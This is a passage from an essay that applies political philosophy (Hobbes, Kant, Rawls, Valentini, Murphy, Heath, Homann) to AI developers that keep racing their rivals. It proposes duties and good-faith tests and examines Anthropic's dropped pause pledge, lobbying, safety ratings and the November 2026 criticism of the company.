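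A developer that keeps building because its rivals do can appeal to this exception, but it must then also accept the duty of conscience. Hobbes requires an "unfeigned and constant endeavour" to bring the rules about. He holds that anyone who breaks the rules despite having enough security that others will follow them "seeketh not peace, but war". He also thinks people can break the rules in conscience while keeping them outwardly. A developer would be doing this if it called for a common speed limit while hoping the call would fail.

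Hobbes agrees that nobody has to go first under an agreement that no one can enforce. But once one side has done its part, he thinks it is both unjust and foolish for the other to cheat, because people who say they may deceive their allies can't expect anyone to ally with them. So if two developers agree to pause and one does, the other can no longer justify continuing by saying it has no assurance that its rival will pause.

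His view of speed is less clear. He lets people gather power and even strike first, because some pursue conquest "farther than their security requires", and anyone who only defended themselves would not survive long. But he also says that a person who fights to keep things he does not need and others do is guilty of the war that follows. Together, these passages would let a developer go as fast as its defence requires, but no faster for profit or prestige.

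People without a government judge their own danger, so a frightened or ambitious developer in that position can always conclude that slowing down isn't safe yet. Hobbes wrote that "no man is a fit arbitrator in his own cause", which is a good reason to let an outsider decide. The people he describes are also defending their own lives, whereas a developer is mostly defending its business and risks the lives of bystanders. American developers already operate under a government that could restrain all of them, so only the rivalry between developers in different countries resembles Hobbes's condition of people without a government.

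### Kant's duty to create a common authority

Immanuel Kant agreed with Hobbes that people without a government need not respect each other's property until they are assured that others will do the same, but for a different reason. *Three Defects in the State of Nature* (Ripstein, 2009) explains that Hobbes worries that whoever goes first will be exploited. Kant objects that people who had to hold back without assurance would be serving other people's purposes, which nobody can have an enforceable duty to do. The problem would therefore remain "no matter how good and right-loving human beings might be".

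Kant concludes that people who can't avoid dealing with one another must set up a common authority. Until they do, they don't wrong each other by fighting, but they "do wrong in the highest degree" by being willing to stay in a lawless condition. On this view, two racing developers might have no complaint against each other, but both would be acting wrongly if they were content to have no common rules. They would have a duty to set up a common authority even if both were careful. A voluntary industry pledge wouldn't be enough either. Ripstein explains that such arrangements have no real authority, since any member may leave when its aims change.

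Kant's argument gives a developer less freedom than it may seem to. As Ripstein points out, it applies to property, contracts and other rights that people acquire, and not to people's rights over their own bodies, which others must respect with or without assurance. A developer could use it to explain why it need not give up its market position to rivals that would never do the same, but not to justify endangering the lives of people outside the race.

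Kant's duty is also hard to carry out. No company can create a common authority alone, and American and Chinese companies could not create one together without their governments. Kant tells people what they must aim for but gives little guidance on how much they must sacrifice for it when others refuse to cooperate.

### Rawls and the problem of pointless effort

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American political philosopher John Rawls argued that everyone has a natural duty, which applies even to people who never promised to accept it, to obey just institutions and to "further just arrangements not yet established", provided this does not require too great a sacrifice. Drafting and supporting a law costs a large developer very little compared with training a model, so the expense will rarely excuse it from doing at least that.

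In *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances*, Valentini objects that this duty requires least when people most need it. She imagines John, a shopkeeper willing to put off refurbishing his shop to support a campaign against poverty. About 70% of his fellow citizens won't do their share, and the reform can't succeed without more of them. John's money would be wasted, so Valentini thinks justice does not require him to give it. By the same reasoning, a developer whose rivals were all determined to race would have no duty to contribute to common rules.

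But Valentini adds conditions that make this hard for a developer to claim. John must be highly certain in advance that his effort would be pointless, and no frontier developer has tried a limited pause that could provide such certainty. People must also signal that they are willing to do their share, unless signalling is plainly pointless. If nobody signals, everyone may wrongly conclude that nobody else is willing. People who helped cause an injustice may have to campaign against it to express regret, even without hope of success. Because John kept his money, he can afford to give more to people in need. A developer that can't get a common speed limit might similarly owe more safety research.

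In another of Valentini's cases, a boulder traps a couple in a cave. The tourists outside could move it if they all pushed, but none of them is willing to, and they all know this. Valentini concludes that the tourists are bad people but that none of them breaks a duty to push, because pushing alone would achieve nothing. Robert Goodin had taken a different view in *Excused by the unwillingness of others?* (2012). He argues that other people's unwillingness excuses only someone who would really do his part if they did theirs, so people who are all unwilling can't excuse one another.

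Goodin's view is the better one to apply to frontier developers. If Valentini is right about the tourists, six companies could all refuse to slow down, each citing the other five, and none would breach a duty to slow down. Goodin would excuse only those that were truly willing, and a company can show evidence of its willingness by making a conditional commitment that names the rivals and a date. The boulder is also an imperfect comparison, because one developer that slows down may reduce the danger somewhat even if nobody joins it.

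### Whether to do more than a fair share

Suppose six developers should together spend $6 billion a year on safety research that all of them can use, so each one's fair share is $1 billion. Two of them spend nothing. The other four could make up the difference by spending $1.5 billion each, but people disagree about whether they must.

The legal philosopher Liam Murphy would say they need not. In *The demands of beneficence*, Murphy (1993) proposes that a duty to do good should not become more demanding when people expect others to neglect it. Under his principle, everyone must do as much good as they can, up to the amount they would owe if everyone complied. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, Murphy (2000) treats helping others as a shared task and argues that it is unfair to ask more of people because others have not done their part. On this view, each of the four developers owes $1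 billion, and $2 billion of research remains undone.

This looks wrong in an example from Peter Singer. Ten children are drowning in a pond, and ten adults are standing on the shore. Nine of the adults walk away, but the tenth could save all the children. Hardly anyone thinks she may save one child and go home. Kugelberg and Stemplowska say in *Partial Compliance Theory* that Murphy allows that his principle may not apply to some emergencies, but they find a deeper problem. Suppose one adult quickly and easily saves all ten children. The other nine clearly no longer have to save anyone, so what people owe already depends on what others have done. If a person's share can fall when others do more, it is hard to see why it could never rise when they do less.

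Those who think people must take up the slack would ask the four developers for $1.5 billion each, if they can afford it. But this lets the other two profit from doing nothing, and they may keep doing nothing if they expect the rest to cover for them. *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* (2023) accepts that this is unfair but still defends the duty. Shirkers wrong the people who do their work for them, as well as the people they fail to help. The four developers would have to pay, but they would have a legitimate complaint against the other two.

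David Miller, a political theorist at Oxford, takes a position between these two. In *Taking up the slack?* (2013), he discusses cases such as fishing quotas that some countries keep and others ignore. Valentini describes Miller's view of a case where five people are drowning and five bystanders could rescue them. Miller thinks justice requires each bystander to save one person. If some bystanders leave, the others may have a humanitarian duty to save more, but justice does not require it, because it seems wrong to force people who have already done their part. In the research example, a government could make each developer spend $1 billion. The four willing developers might still have a duty to spend another $500 million each, but nobody could force them to.

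Miller's position can leave people without help they are entitled to, and Miller (2007), in *The Responsibility to Protect Human Rights*, accepts this for military intervention to stop atrocities. He describes a "protection gap" in which victims can rightly demand protection, but every state that could protect them can rightly refuse because the burden is too great, either in itself or compared with what other states are bearing. That would be a poor result if the danger were a catastrophe that could kill everyone.

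The disagreement matters less for a developer's own models. Kugelberg and Stemplowska explain that Murphy's limit applies to duties to help, which he contrasts with each person's individual duty not to harm. A factory owner who has kept his fair share of poison out of a river still may not release the rest. So a developer might use Murphy's view to limit how much safety research it does for the whole industry, but not the testing and safeguards its own models need.

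Taking up the slack for rivals also makes more sense in research than in slowing down. If one developer does extra research and publishes it, everyone can use the results. But if it slows down twice as much because a rival has not slowed at all, it may only give that rival the lead.

### Heath and Homann on competing firms

Business ethicists start from the fact that society wants firms to compete, which the pond example leaves out. The Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath argues in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014) that society allows firms to pursue profit because competition, under the right conditions, gives people better and cheaper goods. Firms may therefore profit by making better products or reducing waste, but not by exploiting market failures, where those conditions do not hold, as when a factory saves money by polluting a river that other people drink from. Heath thinks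 firms must sometimes hold back even when the law lets them go ahead, because lawmakers can't foresee every case. He also thinks firms shouldn't oppose regulations that would correct market failures.

A risk to the public that isn't reflected in an AI model's price is a market failure of this kind. Heath's argument implies that a developer that skips a safety test to launch earlier competes unfairly, because it gains time by putting the public at risk.

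However, a firm that is alone in following Heath's rules may make things worse. Economists call the general problem the theory of the second best, and Kugelberg and Stemplowska illustrate it with an example from Estlund. Pill A cures a patient's pain but causes nausea that is worse than the pain, and pill B stops the nausea. It is best to take both, but if pill B is unavailable, the patient may be better off without pill A. Similarly, slowing down could be part of the best outcome when all developers do it but harmful when only the most careful one does. This is a serious objection to requiring a long unilateral pause, but not to requiring a safety test that takes little time or money and gives nobody else the lead.

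Karl Homann, a German philosopher and economist, starts from the same difficulty. A firm that bears the cost of moral conduct on its own will lose business to firms that don't, and it may go bankrupt without having changed anything. He therefore thinks that morality in a market economy belongs mainly in the rules of competition, not in each firm's decisions. When a firm can't afford to do the right thing alone, it should try to change the rules for everyone, through legislation or a binding agreement. On this view, a footballer who thinks a kind of tackle is too dangerous should ask the league to ban it, but he may keep using it until the league does.

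Firms can easily abuse this argument by calling for new rules and leaving others to campaign for them. Every firm would benefit from a good rule whether or not it campaigned for it, so reform is a collective action problem too. But campaigning costs much less than holding back alone, so a developer that says it can't afford restraint can usually still pay for a campaign. A harder problem is that no legislature can make rules for both American and Chinese developers, so applying Homann's approach across borders depends on treaties.

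Heath and Homann disagree most about expensive precautions that competitors skip. Heath would generally condemn a firm that profits from skipping them too, even if no rule forbids it yet. Homann would accept the firm skipping them if it could not afford to take them alone and was working for a rule that would make everyone take them.

### Five duties that outsiders can check

These theories support five duties for a developer that continues while its rivals race.

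1. **Take every precaution that costs little competitively.** The developer should list the known safeguards it has not adopted and estimate the delay and lost revenue each would cause. If a cheap one is missing, it has broken this duty. Hobbes's exception does not cover cheap precautions, because they make nobody a prey to others, and Murphy's limit does not cover precautions against harm from one's own models. Heath would often require expensive ones as well, while Homann would leave those to common rules.

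2. **Use no more speed than the defence needs.** If a developer needs a one-month lead to keep a careless rival from going first, and it has a three-month lead, it should spend the other two months on safety. The best support for this is Hobbes's condemnation of fighting over superfluous things. His permission to strike first could be used to justify almost any lead, so the developer should state in advance how much it needs and let an outsider assess the figure.

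3. **Work for rules that bind oneself.** Kant, Rawls and Homann all support this duty. Hobbes adds that nobody making peace may keep a right that he would deny to others, so the proposed rule must restrict the developer's own next model and not only its competitors' models. Valentini would release a developer whose efforts were certain to fail. Kant would not let even that developer be content with having no common rules.

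4. **Do not worsen the race.** A developer breaks this duty if it is the first to drop a safeguard that its rivals still use, campaigns against a sensible common limit, or exaggerates a rival's progress to justify its own speed. The duty follows from Heath's argument and from the ordinary duty not to harm people. Hobbes might excuse some of this conduct if the developer had good reason to be afraid. Any new frontier model puts some pressure on rivals, so the duty can only rule out pressure that the developer's defence does not require.

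5. **Stop if the premises prove false.** The developer should write down what evidence would show that its rivals would stop too, that its participation does not reduce the danger, or that it has a better option. It should also name who will judge the evidence and how quickly it would stop. Even Hobbes would withdraw his permission once others had given enough security, but he might want a government to enforce their promises first. Goodin's test is stricter about willingness: a developer that still refused after enough rivals had agreed to do their part could no longer use their earlier unwillingness as an excuse.

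## Testing whether the developer is acting in good faith

Outsiders have to judge an AI developer's good faith by what it does about the race it complains of. A developer acts in good faith if it makes a sincere effort, one that requires sacrifice, to act on its stated reasons and to remove the constraint that it says forces it to race. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing as So8res, is unsure whether it can be moral to build a dangerous technology because one would do it more safely than others. He is confident only that anyone who does so must also do everything they can to "change the circumstances".

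### Cheap statements and costly acts

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and is not bound by it. Suppose an outsider thinks a developer is as likely to be sincere as not. Suppose also that 90% of sincere developers would call for a slowdown, and so would 60% of insincere ones, because the call makes them look responsible. After hearing the call, the outsider should put the chance that the developer is sincere at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, only slightly higher than the initial 50%.

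Suppose that 40% of sincere developers would delay a major model by two months, but only 5% of insincere ones would. A delay then raises the chance that a developer is sincere from 50% to 89%. Not delaying lowers it only to 39%, because most sincere developers would not have delayed either. So making a sacrifice can be strong evidence of good faith even when not making it is weak evidence of bad faith.

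A sacrifice is evidence of good faith only if an insincere company would be less willing to make it. The economist Michael Spence argued similarly in 1973 that employers can treat a degree as evidence of ability only if it is harder for less able people to get. Anthropic's six-week training delay meets this condition only if the company was otherwise ready to start. A developer can also arrange to face consequences later if it breaks its word, which the political scientist James Fearon called tying one's hands. Admitting an embedded evaluator who is free to publish does this, because the evaluator could expose a broken promise.

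An act that looks like a sacrifice can also benefit the developer. Dawn recalls that Elon Musk backed the call for a six-month halt in 2023. He had registered xAI in the same month as the call, and a halt by the leaders would have helped a newcomer catch up. Leaders can have the opposite motive, since rules that slow everyone tend to keep them ahead. Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), because a warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises it.

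A developer with a commercial motive for proposing a rule may also be sincere, but the proposal is weaker evidence of good faith. An outsider can ask whether the rule would burden the developer more than its rivals, and whether the developer supported the same rule when it was behind. Amodei's proposal that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for research does fairly well on the first test. The company whose models speed up research the most would lose the most by waiting, and in late 2026 that may well be Anthropic.

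### Promises kept or changed openly

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before another summit in February 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Meta published its framework a week early. xAI published a draft and promised a final version within three months, but took about six months to publish it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, several weeks before it published a safety report on the model, and 60 British parliamentarians later accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments.

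Google has also changed a promise openly. In 2018 it said it would not develop AI for weapons, and in February 2025 it removed that pledge. In a post announcing the new principles, Hassabis and a colleague cited global competition for leadership in AI. Readers could at least see the change and the reason given for it, which would have been hidden if Google had quietly ignored the pledge.

Anthropic has so far kept its September promise on embedded evaluators. Amodei wrote at the end of November that the company had begun working with them, but by then it had dropped a much better-known promise.

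### Whether Anthropic broke its promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy required a pause or delay "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". The company could amend the policy with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but it said it expected most changes to be incremental, such as adding a safety level or adjusting the tests. In October 2024 it widened the exception for cases where competitors were reckless, on the condition that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and put substantial resources into urging the American government to regulate. In February 2026 it removed the commitment to pause without claiming that the exception applied.

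Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, a reference to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Habryka says they contrasted the policy with vaguer assurances about not advancing AI capabilities, and told him he should absolutely hold the company to it. Another critic wrote that people had chosen careers because of the commitment.

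Mowshowitz saw a similarity to an earlier dispute. Many people, including him, had understood that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. When it did, they learned that it had never strictly promised not to. He thinks the company must have known what people believed and did nothing to correct them.

Holden Karnofsky, who pressed for the February change, told critics that he was not at Anthropic when it wrote the original policy and had always regarded it as a first version. He said he had seen other large projects change almost beyond recognition and would never have agreed that only the policy's details could change. He had earlier written about including escape clauses in such commitments in case a careless rival was about to pull ahead. He also said he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what and who had relied on those promises.

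Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, once insisted publicly that the policy was very clear about when the company would pause. He now says he meant that the policy set clear conditions, not that Anthropic would never change them. Habryka replies that a company hasn't committed to pausing under a condition if it can change the commitment whenever that condition is about to be met.

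Karnofsky's request for specifics is fair, because Habryka's account is one person's memory of private conversations with people he doesn't name. But Habryka says Karnofsky himself was an exception, always clear and consistent, which someone out to blame the whole company would be unlikely to say. Hubinger's remarks were public, and an ordinary reader could easily have taken them as an assurance.

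The philosopher Thomas Scanlon's account of promising distinguishes two duties. Someone who knowingly leads another person to count on them to do something, when that person wants the assurance, must normally do it or get that person's consent not to. The duty is weaker for someone who has carelessly led others to rely on an expectation. They must take reasonable steps to prevent those people's loss, and a timely warning may be enough.

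Anthropic met much of the weaker duty. It announced the change openly and before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word, and Mowshowitz gives it credit for both. But a warning in 2026 came too late for anyone who had joined the company in 2023 because of the commitment. If Habryka's account is accurate, Anthropic's staff gave people assurances that created the stronger duty, and the company did not keep them. It followed its own procedure for amending the policy, so it did not break the policy's rules. Anthropic probably broke a promise to the people its staff had assured, but not to someone who had only read the 2024 text and its exception.

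Breaking the promise may still have been right. Mowshowitz says that almost nobody wants Anthropic to make a senseless pause just because it once said it would. But the episode makes the company's later promises, including the 14-day wait, weaker evidence unless someone outside the company can penalise it for breaking them. Mowshowitz has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost.

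### Positions on bills that would bind the company

A developer that says it needs common rules can show that it is sincere whenever a legislature considers some. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill required developers to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. SB 53, a milder law that California adopted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. Meanwhile, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, an example of federal preemption, in which national law overrides state law.

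| Developer | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Preemption (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it | Opposed the moratorium |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead | Asked for preemption |
| Google | Objected | Did not endorse it | Asked for preemption |
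| Meta | Objected | Called it a positive step after it became law | Reportedly lobbied for the moratorium |

Musk also supported SB 1047, when xAI was behind the leaders. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The US Senate removed the moratorium from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

Anthropic has the best record of the four, though the amendments it sought to SB 1047 count against it. The original bill would have let California's attorney general sue a developer over unsafe practices before a catastrophe. Anthropic asked legislators to remove most of that power, and they did. The Future of Life Institute describes this as refusing to back the bill until lawmakers had stripped out key provisions. The criticism has merit because enforcement before a disaster matters most when the disaster could be irreversible.

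Amodei says nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that a law drafted then could have imposed pointless requirements while missing the most important dangers. Anthropic therefore favoured starting with transparency. He says it helped to pass SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. Anthropic gave up fairly little by endorsing these bills, because it already published most of what such laws require. Supporting SB 1047 unamended would have been stronger evidence of good faith.

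In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture over its support for state laws. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, replied that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers and that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. A company trying to crush small competitors would be unlikely to want them exempted. Lawfare notes, however, that start-ups dispute whether such thresholds free them from the burden of these laws.

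### Anthropic's legislative proposals of 2026

In June 2026 Amodei said that transparency was no longer enough and compared frontier models to aircraft. His proposal would require an outside body to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or deter the release of a model that failed. Developers would also have to protect their model weights and report safety incidents promptly. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that this went further than the Trump administration's executive order. Anthropic also promised "substantial financial backing" for the proposal.

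The June plan would bind Anthropic's own next model, which counts strongly in its favour. But its blocking power would apply only to deployment, and a company can use a model for research without deploying it to customers. The plan therefore did less about recursive self-improvement than Amodei's warnings seemed to require. His November outline goes further. Under its five principles, developers would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself, and would slow progress at the frontier as a whole.

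In October, someone leaked to the press a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that one reaction was "viscerally angry". The draft would also have overridden much state law, which is why Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than passing nothing.

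Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft translated the June proposal into legislative language at policymakers' request and left out some things the company wanted. He said the ideas in Amodei's September essay were too new for the company to know whether they could become law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that a draft bill is never a company's ideal, but objects that the first draft in a negotiation sets expectations and that Anthropic was content to start from a weak one as late as September.

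Cimino's explanation accounts for the missing speed limits, since a few weeks is little time to draft a new kind of law. But it doesn't explain why the draft would override state laws, which Anthropic had defended a year earlier when Congress threatened them without offering a national standard. A company's private proposals to legislators are usually better evidence of what it will settle for than its public statements, so the draft should count for more than the June essay. Anthropic said it would revise the draft. If the next version includes the 60-to-90-day wait, that will be better evidence of good faith than the November essay was.

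### Political spending

Political spending shows how much a company cares about a result, but outsiders still have to find out which result it wants. According to their federal disclosures, Anthropic spent $720,000 on lobbying in 2024, OpenAI spent $1.76 million, and Meta, which has many interests besides AI, spent $24.4 million.

Spending on elections is easier to interpret. In August 2025 a group of investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates), with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who gave as an individual. The super PAC opposed Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Meta set up its own super PACs and committed tens of millions of dollars. On 12 February 2026 Anthropic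 gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Anthropic gave money to the side it says it supports. But it announced the same day that it had raised $30 billion, about 1,500 times as much as it gave. Brockman may have been inconsistent. Fifteen months after Leading the Future launched, he and Altman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. He may have changed his mind as AI advanced, and he could show this by funding a campaign for those limits.

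Anthropic's politics also expose it to harm beyond the money it donates. Fortune (2026) describes a dispute in August in which Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two months later the company warned investors that its views on safety might bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Such a warning would not usually be needed if the company's statements about safety carried no risk for it.

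### Safety budgets, fundraising and launches

OpenAI made the clearest promise about safety resources. In July 2023 it said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on the control of superintelligent AI. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team.

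Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing risks, informing the public about them and advocating regulation. That is too vague to check. A developer could publish the share of its computing power that goes to safety research and let an auditor confirm it. Safety research would need a careful definition, because much of the work that makes a model obey instructions also makes it easier to sell. A reasonable rule would be to count only work that the company would still do if that work brought in no customers.

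Fundraising alone is a poor test of good faith, because every frontier developer needs a great deal of money. A better test is what the company tells investors it will do with the money. In a 2023 pitch that TechCrunch obtained, Anthropic described an algorithm for AI "self-teaching" and said that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". A company that wanted only to keep pace with careless rivals would have had less reason to offer investors the prospect of a lead that nobody could close.

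A launch can show whether a developer puts speed ahead of safety checks. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, a day before Google's annual conference, and employees told the Washington Post that the company had squeezed the safety tests into one week. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized it for this. Anthropic released two models on 9 November 2026 and announced its training delay three weeks later. The order of these two events matters less than whether Anthropic tested the models as thoroughly as it had promised, which an embedded evaluator could establish.

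### What developers tell different audiences

A developer that believes its own warnings should describe the danger in much the same way to investors, legislators and the public. Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the United States should create an agency to license powerful AI models. Two years later, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership. He may have changed his mind, but AI had become more capable in the meantime, so the danger alone does not easily explain the change.

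Anthropic's share filing partly passes this test. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, and that Claude writes over 90% of its code. Anthropic had warned the public about the same trend in June. The facts were consistent, but the tone differed because the company also told investors that self-improving AI was a competitive advantage.

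Interviews show a wider gap between what a developer's staff say and what its chief executive says. Hubinger wrote in 2026 that he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and he put the chance above 10% within a decade. According to So8res, Amodei changed the subject when the journalist Anderson Cooper asked him in September whether he earnestly believed this. Hubinger's estimate was only his own, and a chief executive may honestly hold a lower one, but he should then say what it is.

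### Findings that would make a developer stop

A developer that continues only because certain facts hold should be able to say what evidence would change its mind. Several companies have tried:

- **OpenAI**, in its April 2025 framework, said it would halt development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a "critical" capability. One example is AI that makes a generation's worth of progress in about four weeks and keeps up that pace for several months.
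- **Meta**, in February 2025, said it would stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" certain catastrophes, if it could not reduce the risk. If a rival's model already enabled the same catastrophe, Meta's would presumably not be unique.
- **xAI**, in August 2025, chose as one of its main tests for loss of control that a model should lie in fewer than half of the cases on a benchmark of honesty.
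- **Amodei**, in November 2026, said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He named no finding that would lead to this belief and nobody outside the company who could declare it.

OpenAI's example is the best of these because an outsider with access could measure it, although the company reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival was less careful. xAI's threshold is so lenient that passing it is almost no evidence of safety. Amodei's promise is broader, since it would end the whole enterprise instead of one model, but it depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe.

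### The November 2026 statements against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition of scientists, lawyers, writers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". They accused it of using safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation", and concluded that it is "not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised the statement. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports that about 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November.

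The signatories seldom agree about AI. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, campaigners for a pause, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible. Irving, who proposed the limited pause, and Christopher Kutz, the philosopher who writes about complicity, also signed. Some have commercial interests. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face.

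The Future of Life Institute, whose two leaders signed the joint statement, published its own statement the same day. Its chair, Max Tegmark, called Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies" in the pursuit of self-improvement, and said it wears "two faces", warning the public of extinction while boasting to investors. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, asked Anthropic to stop that pursuit immediately and to push for binding laws requiring its competitors to stop too. The institute also cited a report by METR as evidence that Anthropic's work has sped up AI development nearly twofold. It says the joint statement includes a call to "curb Anthropic's political influence", but that call does not appear in the text on the coalition's site.

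Some of the charges are better supported than others. Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but not quietly, since it announced the February change and published every version of the policy. "Self-serving" fits the amendments to SB 1047 and perhaps the October draft, but not a proposal to let the government block Anthropic's own releases. The charge of racing while warning is true and is based on Anthropic's own documents. Whether it shows bad faith depends on whether the company's defence of racing is sound, and the joint statement doesn't discuss that defence. Aguirre partly answers it by asking for laws that also bind Anthropic's competitors.

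Amodei's essay of 30 November discusses many of the same issues. He admits that Anthropic has surely made many mistakes in trying to lead without speeding up the field, but says that its record validates the strategy. He presents the training delay and the 14-day wait as steps towards obeying the law he proposes. These measures partly meet Aguirre's demand for binding legislation but fall far short of his demand to stop.

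### Independent ratings

The Future of Life Institute also grades AI companies on safety. Its panel of experts has given these overall marks:

| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C | C |
| xAI | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F |

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the latest edition, and that the institute found the largest companies had weakened key commitments. In July 2025, SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies' risk management, gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%.

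The organisation that called Anthropic the most guilty company in November had ranked it the safest in July. Both judgements can be right, because the index covers many practices, from testing to whistleblowing, while Tegmark was speaking only of the drive towards self-improving AI. Anthropic's mark did not change after it dropped its promise to pause, which suggests that the index gives little weight to that promise or that improvements elsewhere made up for dropping it.

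### How these tests can mislead

Anyone who applies the tests after the event will be tempted to think the result was obvious. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who learn how a historical conflict ended believe they would have predicted it. After Anthropic changed its policy in February, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked people to notice that he had been right to call the policy empty. A reader searched for a written prediction and found none, and Habryka replied that Yudkowsky had made such predictions in 2024 in front of about thirty people. Mikhail Samin, another critic, has a stronger claim to foresight because he published an essay in November 2025 calling Anthropic untrustworthy unless its governance changed.

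Tests of good faith work better if outsiders write them down before the results arrive. They could record now that they expect Anthropic to start pretraining no earlier than January, to follow the 14-day wait for each new frontier model, and to put speed limits in its next draft bill. They could record equally specific expectations of OpenAI, which has proposed capability limits but has not promised a date for following them.

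Selective disclosure distorts comparisons between companies. Most of the evidence against Anthropic comes from what it published itself or had to file before selling shares. A company that publishes little gives critics fewer contradictions to find. In 1981 the economist Paul Milgrom showed that if buyers know a seller could prove a product's quality, they should treat the seller's silence as bad news. An evaluator can likewise give a developer no credit for anything it could easily disclose but doesn't. But this rule is unfair when disclosure isn't the company's choice. Chinese developers do not lobby in public or file accounts of political spending, so DeepSeek's silence about Chinese legislation reveals much less than Meta's silence about an American bill would.

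The tests also favour companies that write well. Evaluators can credit Amodei for the proposals in his long essays, and a published framework earns marks whether or not anyone follows it. A developer could improve its standing by hiring a good policy team, without making any model safer. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks this problem began with Anthropic's first policy, which in her view focused on future catastrophes and neglected the harm that ordinary errors and misuse cause today. A company that defines safety for itself can pass tests of sincerity that rely on its definition. Evaluators should therefore give more weight to what a company has paid for, delayed or let others inspect than to what it has written, and include harms that it did not choose to discuss.

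## Judging the explanation given to the public

A developer could estimate the risks correctly and act in good faith, and still be deciding by itself how much danger everyone else faces. The people in danger never agreed to this, and most of them can't tell whether the estimate is sound. The developer owes them public justification, which means reasons they could examine, contest and reasonably accept. Amodei accepts part of this, since he wrote in September that "society must have a say in how this technology is used".

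### Being right and having the right to decide

Suppose an engineer is convinced that a dam above a town will burst unless someone opens a sluice, which would flood the farms on one side of the river. If the dam will burst in ten minutes, she should open the sluice. If it will hold for a week and the town council meets that evening, the council should decide, even if she later turns out to be right. Frontier developers are closer to the second case, because they have been warning about the danger for years and have had time to ask others to decide.

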